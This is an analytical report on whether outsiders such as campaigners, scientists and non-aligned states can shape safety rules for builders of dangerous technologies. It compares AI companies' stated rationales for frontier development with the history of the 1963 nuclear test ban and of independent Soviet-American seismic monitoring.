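# Can Outsiders Shape Safety Rules for a Technology They Do Not Build? Evidence from Arms Control, Nuclear Safety, Internet Standards and AI

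## The question and how an outsider's influence can be tested

Many of the rules that make dangerous technologies safer bind the parties who helped write them. Nuclear-armed states negotiate limits on nuclear weapons, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish policies for testing their own models. Campaigners, scientists, judges and governments without such weapons also want a say, but the rules would restrict nothing they have, so nobody strictly needs their agreement. This report examines whether these outsiders can get a state or company to accept a safety rule it would not have chosen, and whether they do better or worse than someone who builds the technology and argues for safety from that position. Arms-control scholars have worked on the first question for decades. The second matters a good deal in AI, where two of the leading companies have justified building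 the technology partly by what building it lets them do for safety.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To be effective in addressing AGI's impact on society, the company wrote, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", and "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The word "alone" could mean that advocates gain something from also having a laboratory, or, more strongly, that advocates without one cannot achieve enough to matter. The stronger claim can be checked against a long record, because people who built nothing were trying to restrain the builders of nuclear weapons in the 1950s.

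The charter also limited this claim by promising that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published by OpenAI's chief executive in April 2026, lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It includes neither the promise nor the cutting-edge passage. Altman does not retract the older passage, and OpenAI still had the charter on its website that August. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared the two documents and also found no mention of stepping aside in the new one. In June, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the guide to its public policy work.

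Some of the new sentences even suggest the opposite. "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone," Altman writes, and he wants democratic processes, not only AI labs, to settle the key decisions. This is weak evidence of a change of mind about building, because OpenAI has kept building at the frontier. A company that describes itself as "a much larger force in the world" may just have less need to argue for a position it already holds.

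### The case for building, and the case against

Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers, argued in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that some dangers might appear only in near-human-level systems, that several safety methods work only on large models, and that if large models are dangerous, the evidence will have to come from those models. It acknowledged that safety-minded research can also speed up the arrival of the technology it is meant to make safe.

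Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since put more weight on influence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a "race to the top", in which a company builds carefully, still succeeds commercially, and so gets companies to compete on safety. His November follow-up essay, as quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, explains one way this is supposed to work. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", he says, a few such messages make the other companies much more interested in the practice, and customers or the press sometimes have a similar effect. A campaign group seldom competes for the same engineers, so it has no comparable way to influence these companies.

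Builders also get consulted, and they have money. On its *Policy* page, Anthropic refers to a "front-row seat" to the technology and lists laws it has backed in California, New York and Illinois. In June 2026 Amodei announced a legislative proposal on testing frontier models (the most capable ones) and a policy framework on job losses, with "substantial financial backing" for both. As for being copied, he had claimed in a newspaper article a year earlier that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted disclosure policies similar to Anthropic's, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He also argued there that legislation might become necessary to keep companies disclosing, because their incentives could change as models grew more powerful. So even the main proponent of the race to the top did not expect it to hold by itself. Nearly all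 the evidence for the race also comes from Anthropic itself.

The opposite view is that those who build the technology lose the independence that makes their advice worth hearing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects that every one of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise any of them once it gets in the way. The general worry is that a company that needs billions for computing power has to keep its investors content, so it would be unlikely to lobby for a rule that seriously threatened their returns.

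OpenAI's own history is often cited as evidence on this question. Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit, and that investors who share in the profits now sit on its board. The change in wording is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new statement, that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", is almost identical to the mission sentence in the 2018 charter, which discussed safety in the lines that followed. The loss of the promise to step aside is better evidence, because keeping that promise would have required the company to give something up.

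A subtler objection comes from the policy writer Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, an essay of late 2025. Leicht thinks that building at the frontier keeps Anthropic "in the room". A frontier developer's warnings carry weight because it can see how people use its systems and, as a business, has some reason not to raise false alarms. He thinks campaigning weakens this credibility. Once a company wants a particular law, opponents discount any alarming finding it publishes. The company then has a motive to publish something more alarming to compensate, which invites further discounting. He is also unsure how much the campaigning has achieved. Anthropic tried and failed to broker a compromise on one California bill, SB-1047, and he suspects that SB-53, the later transparency law it supported, would have passed anyway.

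thezvi raises a different cost. A company that races to build more powerful systems in order to set a good example gives its rivals two things to imitate, the example and the speed. If the example falls well short of what safety needs, as he thinks it does, the exchange is a poor one even when the imitation works just as Amodei describes.

### Builders, outsiders and the people in between

Comparing these positions across technologies requires terms with fixed meanings. A *builder* is a state or company that makes or operates the technology and decides how to develop it. An *outsider*, such as a campaign, a scientist, a court or a state without the weapon, has no vote in the builder's decisions and no competing product. A *participant* builds, sells or operates the technology and takes part in decisions for that reason. Anthropic is a builder when it trains a model, and a participant when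 legislators ask its opinion of a bill or a rival adopts its testing policy. Its influence in those latter cases is *participation-based leverage*. All these parties are trying to shape a *safety regime*, the rules, inspections, habits and penalties that together limit the harm a technology does.

Some people only partly fit these definitions. Regulators don't build the product, but they can forbid it. Customers who have no vote in the builder's decisions can still take their money elsewhere, as the US government did in its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. Insurers put a price on the risk. Employees work inside the builder, but most have no say in its large decisions. An employee can become an *inside ally* by taking an outsider's proposal to the people who decide. Former insiders no longer build anything, but they draw on what they learned when they did.

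A rough test of whether someone has influence as an outsider is whether people would have listened to them if they had never built the technology. A bishop who condemns nuclear weapons would pass, because his influence doesn't depend on having built any. The answer is less clear for a physicist who left a weapons laboratory and now campaigns against testing. People may listen to her partly because she worked there, so it would be a mistake to treat everything she achieves as evidence of what outsiders can do.

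The embedded evaluator is a newer and contested position. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access employees have, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because a government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argues that an evaluator working beside its staff, with the same skills and a fifth of the salary, will eventually apply for one. He expects something like the relationship between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The first problem to appear, however, was restricted access. By December thezvi was reporting that the companies let evaluators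 in but withheld part of the promised access to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators whom a company admits by choice can see some of what insiders see, but they have no power over what the company does.

### Four ways to move a builder

Suppose a safety measure would cost a builder $100, and the builder expects it to bring $60 worth of avoided accidents and goodwill. The builder will not adopt the measure on its own. An outsider can change several parts of this calculation.

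*Persuasion* changes what the builder believes or wants. If a scientist shows that accidents are more likely than the builder thought, the expected benefit may rise from 60 to 110, and the builder adopts the measure for its own reasons. *Pressure* leaves the expected benefit at 60 but penalises refusal through votes, lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation. Once the builder would lose more than 40 by refusing, it does better to give in. *Conditionality* also leaves the expected benefit of the measure at 60, but somebody grants the builder a thing it wants, such as access to a market or membership of a club, only if it adopts the measure. *Law* makes the measure a standing obligation, usually with a penalty for breaking it. For a builder that considers only money, a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 500 adds 50 to the cost of refusing. Law is useful partly because many builders also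 obey it for other reasons.

With these numbers, all four produce the same behaviour at first, but their effects later differ. When the protesters go home, refusal again carries little penalty, so a builder that still values the measure at 60 has good reason to drop it, while the persuaded builder carries on. Conditionality stops working once the builder has received the prize, unless the giver can take it back. Law survives a loss of public interest but depends on enforcement, and there is seldom a court that can compel a state to comply. A state can also decline to join a treaty, which makes it a *non-party* with no duty to keep the treaty's rules.

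Campaigners mix these methods, often using pressure to get a meeting and then persuasion once they are in it. A government that gave way to pressure may prefer to say afterwards that the arguments convinced it, and the campaigners may prefer to believe that too.

### Three accounts of how outsiders get a hearing

Political scientists have offered several explanations of why a government would listen to people it could ignore. *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992) argues that officials turn to specialists when they face a technical problem they do not understand. If the specialists form a network that shares values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of proof and a policy aim, their common diagnosis can define the problem for officials in several countries at once. Some of the specialists then take government posts, and their view becomes routine.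 *The Emergence of Cooperation* (Adler, 1992) applies this idea to nuclear arms control. American strategists at universities and research institutes worked out a theory of how rival powers could make their arsenals less likely to start a war. People from this circle advised or joined the Kennedy administration, and the ideas reached their Soviet counterparts in time to inform the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

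This example strongly supports the view that ideas can shape policy, but it is less clear evidence of outsiders' influence, because many of Adler's strategists had government contracts or clearances and the policy they proposed let a nuclear power keep its weapons. Officials also choose their experts. When a minister follows the advice of scientists he picked because he liked their advice, his views have determined the advice he receives.

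*Activists Beyond Borders* (Keck and Sikkink, 1998) describes how groups whose government will not listen can put pressure on it from outside. Such a group sends information to allies abroad, who lobby their own governments or an international organisation to press the first government. Keck and Sikkink call this the boomerang pattern, and they draw it largely from campaigns over human rights, the environment and violence against women. It requires a target government that can be hurt or shamed because it wants aid, trade or respect from the allies' side. A superpower with a nuclear arsenal needs less from foreigners than a small dictatorship does, so the pattern is probably weaker against the biggest builders of a technology, unless the campaign can find a particular foreigner whom the builder cannot do without.

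*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) traces how states come to accept a standard of conduct, or norm. Committed individuals, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, first have to convince some governments one by one. After a tipping point, which in their reading rarely comes before about a third of all states have accepted the norm, others follow quickly, many because they want to count as respectable members of international society. Eventually states observe the norm without much thought. But it also matters which states accept it, because some are what Finnemore and Sikkink call "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For a dangerous technology, the critical states will usually include those that build it, and they have the most to give up. A norm against a weapon can therefore pass its tipping point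 among governments that never wanted the weapon and still have no visible effect on those that did.

### Who would have behaved anyway

The *selection problem* is that those who accept a rule may be those who would have behaved that way without it. In an invented example, 100 states are invited to sign a treaty that bans a weapon. Seventy would never use the weapon even without the treaty, and thirty would. If only the seventy sign, compliance among signatories is 100 per cent, but the treaty has changed nothing. If ten of the other thirty also sign and stop using the weapon, compliance is still 100 per cent, but the treaty has changed the behaviour of ten states.

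Comparing signatories with non-parties does not rescue the measurement. In the first version none of the 70 signatories uses the weapon and all 30 non-parties do. In the second, none of the 80 does and all 20 do. The gap between the two groups is total both times, although one treaty achieved nothing and the other moved a third of the states that were there to be moved. Nor does the list of signatories catch everything. If five of the remaining twenty refuse to sign but give up the weapon because no ally will let them station it any more, the effect is fifteen, and five of those states appear nowhere in the compliance figures. (States are also a crude unit. The ten that signed might own one per cent of the stockpile or most of it.)

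*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) makes the general argument that states mostly comply with their agreements because they mostly sign agreements that ask little of them. It was a reply to other scholars, chiefly Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that states mostly keep their agreements even where nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people suppose. On Downs and his co-authors' view, the important measure of an agreement is its depth, meaning how far it takes states from what they would have done without it. The deeper an agreement is, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the more enforcement the agreement needs. High compliance is therefore what one would expect of a shallow treaty, but a treaty with high compliance is not necessarily shallow, as the ten states in the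 second version show. To tell whether it is, one has to know what the states were planning to do without the treaty.

Participants' influence is just as hard to infer from resemblance alone. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies that resembled Anthropic's, they may have copied Anthropic, but they may also have been responding to the same governments or about to publish something similar anyway.

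### Four questions, and what would answer them

"Influence" is too broad to measure as one thing. Keck and Sikkink separated getting an issue onto the agenda from changing a government's stated position, its procedures, its policy and its behaviour. For weapons, reactors, internet standards and AI, we can use a shorter list of questions: did outsiders change what builders and governments discussed, did they change the text of the rule, did they change what builders did, and did the change last? A campaign can change the discussion without changing what builders do. It can also change what builders do with hardly any text at all, if a builder quietly stops doing something. Whether a change lasts can take years to find out. OpenAI's charter included a promise in 2018 to step aside for a safer project. Eight years later the promise was missing from the company's principles, and no public occasion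 had required the company to keep or break it.

Timing is the easiest evidence to gather and to misuse. It can rule out a claim of influence, since a campaign that began in June did not cause a decision the cabinet made the previous March, but it cannot prove one, because an accident may have prompted both the campaign and the decision. Drafts are better evidence of influence on a rule's wording. If an unusual definition or a particular number first appears in an outsider's proposal, is missing from the builders' early drafts and turns up in the final rule, coincidence is hard to believe. Researchers still have to check whether the clause restricts anything a builder wanted to do.

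The best evidence about conduct is usually what decision-makers wrote before they knew the outcome, such as minutes, internal memoranda and diaries. Memoirs and press statements are worse evidence because by then everyone has a reason to look principled or effective. Amodei's account of the recruits gives only one side. He can report that rivals grew more interested in a practice. The rivals' own records would show whether they adopted it and whether the messages from lost candidates were the reason.

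A rule's influence can also be tested on parties that never consented to it, such as states outside a treaty or companies outside an agreement. Because they did not choose to join, a change in their behaviour cannot be a matter of willing states signing up to what they already did. It may still have another cause, such as a weapon becoming obsolete or a product no longer selling, which one has to rule out before crediting the rule. If their behaviour does not change, the rule may still have changed the conduct of some signatories, but the evidence for that has to come from what those signatories planned before they signed.

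## The campaign against nuclear fallout and the 1963 test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Fallout, the radioactive debris thrown into the air by the explosion, fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One crewman died and several others became seriously ill, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early test-ban talks. Later that year debris from a Soviet test also fell on Japan. After these two tests, people who had no part in the arms race could say that it was harming them.

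In April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" under which the nuclear powers would stop testing while they negotiated on disarmament. India had no nuclear weapons or other concessions to bargain with, and the tests continued. Scientists debated the health risks of fallout. Linus Pauling, who won that year's Nobel Prize in chemistry, predicted that more people would die of cancer if testing in the atmosphere continued. Edward Teller, a leading promoter of the hydrogen bomb, replied that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for a test ban signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

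Nobody in the fallout debate knew how much of it was getting into children. Strontium-90, one of the longer-lived components of fallout, behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass into cows' milk and from milk into bones and teeth. In late 1958 a citizens' group in St Louis, the Committee for Nuclear Information, joined with scientists and dentists at the city's universities to ask parents for their children's milk teeth. Parents sent each tooth with a card giving the child's date of birth, where the mother had lived while pregnant and how she had fed the baby. The laboratory grouped similar teeth, because a single one held too little strontium-90 to measure well, and compared children born in different years. In November 1961 Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey, published the first results in *Science*, showing that strontium-90 had risen among children born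 in the first half of the 1950s. Later results showed that children born around 1963 had roughly fifty times as much in their teeth as those born in 1950.

The survey measured exposure and could not show that any child had fallen ill. Its results were also slow to arrive, because milk teeth form before birth and in the first year of life and fall out six or seven years later. In 1963 the survey therefore had no data on babies born during the heavy testing of 1961 and 1962, and the most alarming figures came after the treaty. Before then, the survey could confirm that fallout was accumulating in children's bodies and involve thousands of families in the research.

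### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Some of the best evidence that public opinion affected the builders comes from a meeting in late March 1958. In *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, a note for his own files, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, recorded proposing that the United States finish its coming test series and then stop testing for two years. He expected the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to announce a halt within days, and he told Eisenhower that "good world opinion was vital to our cause in the long run". The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss, opposed the idea, as did the deputy defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and it was dropped. In the statement he had drafted for the President, Dulles still maintained that testing added an "insignificant amount" of radiation and was not dangerous to humanity.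 He was therefore willing to stop the tests to satisfy people whose main argument he would not accept, at least in public.

Khrushchev's government announced its halt to testing on 31 March, nine days after finishing a large series of tests. Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as a gimmick, but it put Washington under "great political pressure", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The campaigners had helped make testing unpopular, and the Soviet Union, a rival builder, was now using that unpopularity against the United States.

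By July Eisenhower expected to have to stop nuclear testing. Greene (1958), in *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*, recorded him and Dulles discussing growing foreign pressure to do so. Eisenhower was inclined to tell the Atomic Energy Commission to add any tests it really needed to the series already under way, since a political decision would probably come soon. On 22 August he offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October, provided the Soviet Union did not resume its own tests. All three nuclear powers tested intensively in the weeks before that date.

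Eisenhower, who was under pressure from abroad, also had advisers who sided with the campaign. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported in April 1958 that a ban would carry little risk for the United States and bring large political advantages. The panel thought that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. Bethe had helped to design the first atomic bombs, however, so his influence was not simply that of an outsider.

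That July and August, experts from both blocs met in Geneva to discuss whether anyone could police a ban. They soon agreed that they could detect tests in the air and under water. Underground tests were harder because they had to be distinguished from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first wave to reach a distant instrument should move the ground upwards everywhere, whereas an earthquake should push it down at some stations. Two American physicists wanted at least five stations to record this first movement for each event, which they calculated would require about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet side proposed only 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to pick up the sound of tests in the air, and maintained that existing earthquake stations could deal with underground tests. The experts settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts. Its author expected it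 to identify nine in ten events the size of a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would visit the sites of the rest.

The agreement soon lost its technical basis. After new underground tests in October 1958, American officials said that the threshold would be nearer 20 kilotons than five. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales find that the true number was approximately zero. Other American researchers calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity would make its signal up to 300 times weaker. Outside scientists sometimes caught official errors. The Atomic Energy Commission claimed that instruments had picked up its first fully contained underground test only as far as 250 miles away, but raised the figure to about 2,300 miles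 after scientists protested. But most of the relevant data came from the builders' own explosions, and few people outside government could check the more elaborate estimates quickly.

The halt lasted almost three years for the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. France exploded its first bomb in February 1960, against the recommendations of the UN General Assembly. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it began a series it had clearly been preparing for some time. On 24 October Khrushchev answered a letter from Pauling, giving his reasons for resuming, and six days later his government exploded the largest bomb ever tested. Pauling wrote to him again from Moscow on 2 December, in a letter now held by Oregon State University, to suggest inviting American and British seismologists to the Soviet Union. Khrushchev was happy to correspond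 with an opponent of testing, but their letters did not stop any tests.

### The non-aligned states' memorandum

Negotiations resumed in March 1962 in a committee of eighteen countries, eight of which belonged to neither bloc. On 16 April these eight (Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic) submitted a joint memorandum. The West wanted international control posts on Soviet soil and compulsory inspections, which Moscow called a cover for spying. The eight proposed that each country run its own observation posts and that an international commission of scientists examine the data. If something looked suspicious, the country concerned could invite the commission to visit. The memorandum left vague whether the country could also refuse a visit, which made the text easier for both sides to discuss but did not help them agree on it.

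The eight had certainly changed what the builders discussed. The Soviet delegate said that his government accepted the memorandum as a basis for a solution. At a later meeting, according to the United Nations record, a Western delegate doubted that the Soviet government had ever shown a real willingness to negotiate on it. The American delegation privately reported that for four weeks it had addressed every statement on the test ban to the memorandum, while taking care not to accept anything inconsistent with its own position (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*).

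They probably changed a draft too. In August the United States and Britain proposed a comprehensive treaty with nationally manned stations and a fifteen-member scientific commission, including seven members from non-aligned countries. *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963), the American negotiator's account of the talks, describes the nationally manned stations and their smaller number as significant changes from the Western draft of 1961. The memorandum was not the only cause, because new American research had also made a smaller network look adequate. But the proposal came after the memorandum and closely resembled it. This draft never became a treaty, and the 1963 treaty included none of these arrangements.

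### Pugwash and the black boxes

Pugwash takes its name from the village in Nova Scotia where scientists from East and West first met in 1957. Its founders included the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the wartime atomic bomb project. Participants met in private and spoke as individuals, so they could try out ideas without committing their governments to them. Those with official contacts then passed the ideas on to them. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet group, saw this as the purpose of the meetings. He wrote in 1972 that they brought together people who knew the problems and could "unofficially inform" the government bodies that dealt with them.

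Such a channel needs people governments will listen to, so the participants were rarely complete outsiders. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on Pugwash, notes that American delegates sometimes kept in close touch with the White House to strengthen their standing with foreign colleagues. The State Department forbade some official advisers to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Communist governments exercised much tighter control.

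At the tenth conference, in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed that each country host sealed, automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes". The instruments would record earthquakes and explosions without foreign staff, and the seals were meant to stop the host from altering the record. In November the Soviet government took up the scientists' idea in Geneva, proposing black boxes as a substitute for both internationally supervised stations and inspections. Within weeks it had named three possible sites.

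The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, was already answering questions about it in Parliament. According to Hansard (1962), the official record of debates, he said the boxes might reduce the number of unidentified events but would not remove the need for verification. He added that a useful network would require many instruments and people to service them, and that somebody might interfere with the equipment. But he promised to use the boxes if they brought an agreement nearer.

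Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, dated 28 December 1962, objected more precisely that the three Soviet sites lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes. Stations there would help to detect tremors, but showing that a suspicious tremor was only an earthquake required stations close to where earthquakes happen. He also pointed out that none of the American scientists who signed the proposal was a seismologist or represented the government. Khrushchev agreed in January to move two of the stations. By the end of that month the Americans thought as few as seven stations might be enough, but the Soviet side would accept only three.

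Inspections were the larger obstacle. Khrushchev offered two or three a year, believing that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had indicated that the United States might accept between two and four. Dean insisted that he had never gone below eight to ten. He started from a ratio of one inspection for every five unidentified events, which gave 12 inspections for 60 events and 20 for 100. But American research in 1962 suggested that the Soviet Union would have only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year large enough to be covered by earlier proposals. At the same ratio, that makes two or three inspections, which is what Khrushchev offered. The comparison is a little unfair to Dean, because the new draft also banned smaller explosions, which would have left more events to explain, but it does suggest that the disagreement was not purely technical.

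In April 1963 the press reported a Western offer that averaged slightly more than four inspections a year, though the State Department denied that its ambassador had discussed a specific number with Khrushchev. By then Khrushchev was hinting that he might withdraw even his own offer, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. It was also unclear whether Kennedy could have got a deal ratified. Teller was telling Republican congressmen that the Soviet terms amounted to an unpoliced moratorium, and Richards and Zavales judge that a comprehensive ban lacked the necessary support in Congress even if the two governments had agreed on a number. Better instruments could narrow the disagreement over earthquakes, but they could not resolve Khrushchev's distrust of inspectors or senators' distrust of him.

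Seismologists found that earthquakes produce much stronger waves along the earth's surface than explosions of similar size, which allowed them to tell the two apart from far away. By the late 1960s, a few years too late for the test ban, they could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963.

### Why the governments signed

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, without a halt to underground tests. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the text in Moscow in ten days, and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. The treaty was almost identical to a partial ban that the West had proposed the previous August. It did not provide for black boxes, a commission or inspections, because each government expected to detect violations with its own instruments.

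The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is one common explanation for the 1963 treaty. Khrushchev told Kennedy that December that resolving the crisis had made it possible to solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. The crisis can help explain why he accepted in 1963 what he had rejected a year before. But it cannot explain why the West was offering this kind of treaty, because the Western draft predated the crisis and Eisenhower had proposed banning only tests in the air and the oceans as early as April 1959.

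Worry about new nuclear states does less to explain why the treaty banned only some tests. It gave Kennedy a reason to want a ban, and he said in March 1963 that a future president might face 15 to 25 countries with nuclear weapons. But a partial ban left newcomers free to test underground, although that was harder for them. France and China, whose plans it would have disrupted most, refused to sign.

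The United States could accept the treaty because it still allowed underground testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it only on conditions that included an extensive underground programme, and Kennedy agreed. American strategy was also shifting towards targeting Soviet weapons, which reduced the need for very large warheads and for testing them in the air. Public concern had helped to create the underground option. Gerald Johnson, who ran tests for the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalled that worry about fallout had stimulated the development of underground testing, partly because in 1956 his team had to wait up to three weeks for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable.

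Although the concession gave up little, the official records contain a reason for making it. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, from after Dulles had left office, Eisenhower refers to "growing evidence" that testing was damaging health and to recent articles about strontium-90. He was coming to the view that the United States should stop testing in the atmosphere and leave underground and space tests out of a treaty. He accepted the argument about fallout, but only as a reason to end atmospheric tests. This looks more like persuasion than the pressure of 1958 did.

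The other leaders left a more mixed record. In a television address on the new treaty, Kennedy spoke of children with cancer and leukaemia, the spread of nuclear weapons, and easing tension with Moscow. His earlier letter to Khrushchev had cited Congress's concern about inspections, and this domestic pressure made a full ban harder. Macmillan's emotional appeal helped to restart talks in early 1962, and opposition members pressed him to do more, but that November he defended British tests in Parliament, saying they had kept Britain's position relative to the two larger powers. In letters that winter, Khrushchev wrote of preventing thermonuclear catastrophe and said he had offered inspections, which he considered unnecessary, solely for the sake of agreement. Because he was writing to a negotiating partner, the letters are weak evidence of how far public opinion moved him.

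### How much credit the campaigners deserve

Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), credits the mass movement against testing with much of the change. He argues that governments that had wanted to keep testing held back because they feared for their standing with the public. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, is often quoted in support. He mainly credited Pauling and the campaign groups Women Strike for Peace and SANE, rather than the arms controllers in government, with moving Kennedy towards the treaty.

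Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who worked in the Russian archives, makes a different argument about Moscow in *Unarmed Forces*. He finds that contacts between scientists and activists across the blocs at times played a crucial part in moderating Soviet policy, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), he adds that respect for scientists gave them privileged access to Soviet leaders. In the United States, scientists had to compete with other groups for access, and popular activism mattered more. Both accounts could therefore be right, since they concern different capitals.

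Critics have called Pugwash either negligible or an unwitting asset of Soviet foreign policy. The black boxes give the second charge some support, because Moscow promptly used them to argue against inspections. But the charge does less to explain why the Soviet government ignored the same campaigners and resumed testing in 1961. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) are more cautious than these critics, concluding that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. Its influence is hard to establish because many of the relevant documents remain classified and its methods were deliberately informal.

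Pugwash's supporters sometimes cite a 1972 Soviet report in which Millionshchikov listed the 1963 treaty among six agreements that he said had resulted from Pugwash proposals. He was writing to the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and Evangelista and colleagues describe the report as an attempt to justify continued government support. It is therefore a self-assessment by someone with an interest in showing that Pugwash had influence. The report also claimed, more modestly, that governments had examined several Pugwash proposals. This is plainly true of the black boxes, but the 1963 treaty did not provide for them.

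The testing record is easier to establish. By the usual tallies, governments had carried out about 460 tests in the air, under water or in space before the treaty. Afterwards there were about 70, all French or Chinese. Governments had also conducted roughly 120 underground tests by August 1963. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests over the following three decades, while other tallies are closer to 1,400. Even using the lower figure, the world's average rate of testing, above and below ground, rose from about 32 a year before the treaty to about 45 a year between 1963 and the mid-1990s.

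The treaty did end a practice that its main signatories had recently valued. The United States, for example, had resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962 despite appeals from allies and non-aligned states. Most of the other 113 countries that signed by the end of 1963 had no nuclear weapons to test. The two important non-parties eventually moved their tests underground too, France after 1974 and China after 1980. Outside pressure may have contributed in France's case, since Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice in 1973, but by then both France and China were also able to test underground. A comprehensive ban did not come until 1996, ten years after scientists without a government mandate began monitoring the Soviet test site.

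## Scientists who monitored nuclear tests without a government mandate, 1986 to 1996

After 1963 the remaining question was whether to ban underground tests, and governments that wanted to continue them could say that nobody could police a full ban. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but the United States did not ratify it until 1990. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit and refused to resume talks on a comprehensive ban. On 6 August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet testing and asked Reagan to do the same, but Reagan declined.

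The following summer an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), installed seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The fullest account of the project is *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, by von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), who all took part in the work or in related exchanges. They link the seismometers to the American law that stopped testing in 1992 and to the comprehensive treaty of 1996. Some steps in their account are well supported by documents, while others rest mainly on the order of events.

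### What the experts disagreed about

The most alarming figure in the dispute came from an old calculation that testing a bomb in a deep cavern could make its signal 300 times weaker. A bomb buried in solid rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong waves. In a large enough cavern, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the wall, so the wall flexes and springs back, and the waves are much weaker.

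Both governments had tried muffling a nuclear explosion by setting it off in an underground cavity. *The Soviet-American Project on Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a Russian history based on archives and interviews, reports that an American experiment in Mississippi salt in 1966 weakened the signal about 60-fold, where theory had predicted about 200-fold. A Soviet explosion of roughly eight kilotons in 1976, in a cavity some 76 metres across, weakened its signal only about 30-fold. A bigger cavity might have muffled the blast more, but it would also have been harder to dig in secret.

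High frequencies were worth recording partly because the Mississippi cavity muffled them less than low ones. They also help to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion releases its energy almost at once from a small space, whereas an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault, usually over a larger area and a longer time. An explosion therefore produces more high-frequency waves than an earthquake of the same overall size. Von Hippel and colleagues reproduce two traces that a Norwegian array recorded on 14 September 1979. A distant earthquake fills the trace for the band from 1.2 to 3.2 hertz, but the trace for 3.2 to 5.2 hertz shows a narrow spike that analysts identified as a half-kiloton nuclear test in Kazakhstan. Von Hippel and colleagues obviously chose a good example, but it shows how a test can still be visible when it coincides with an earthquake.

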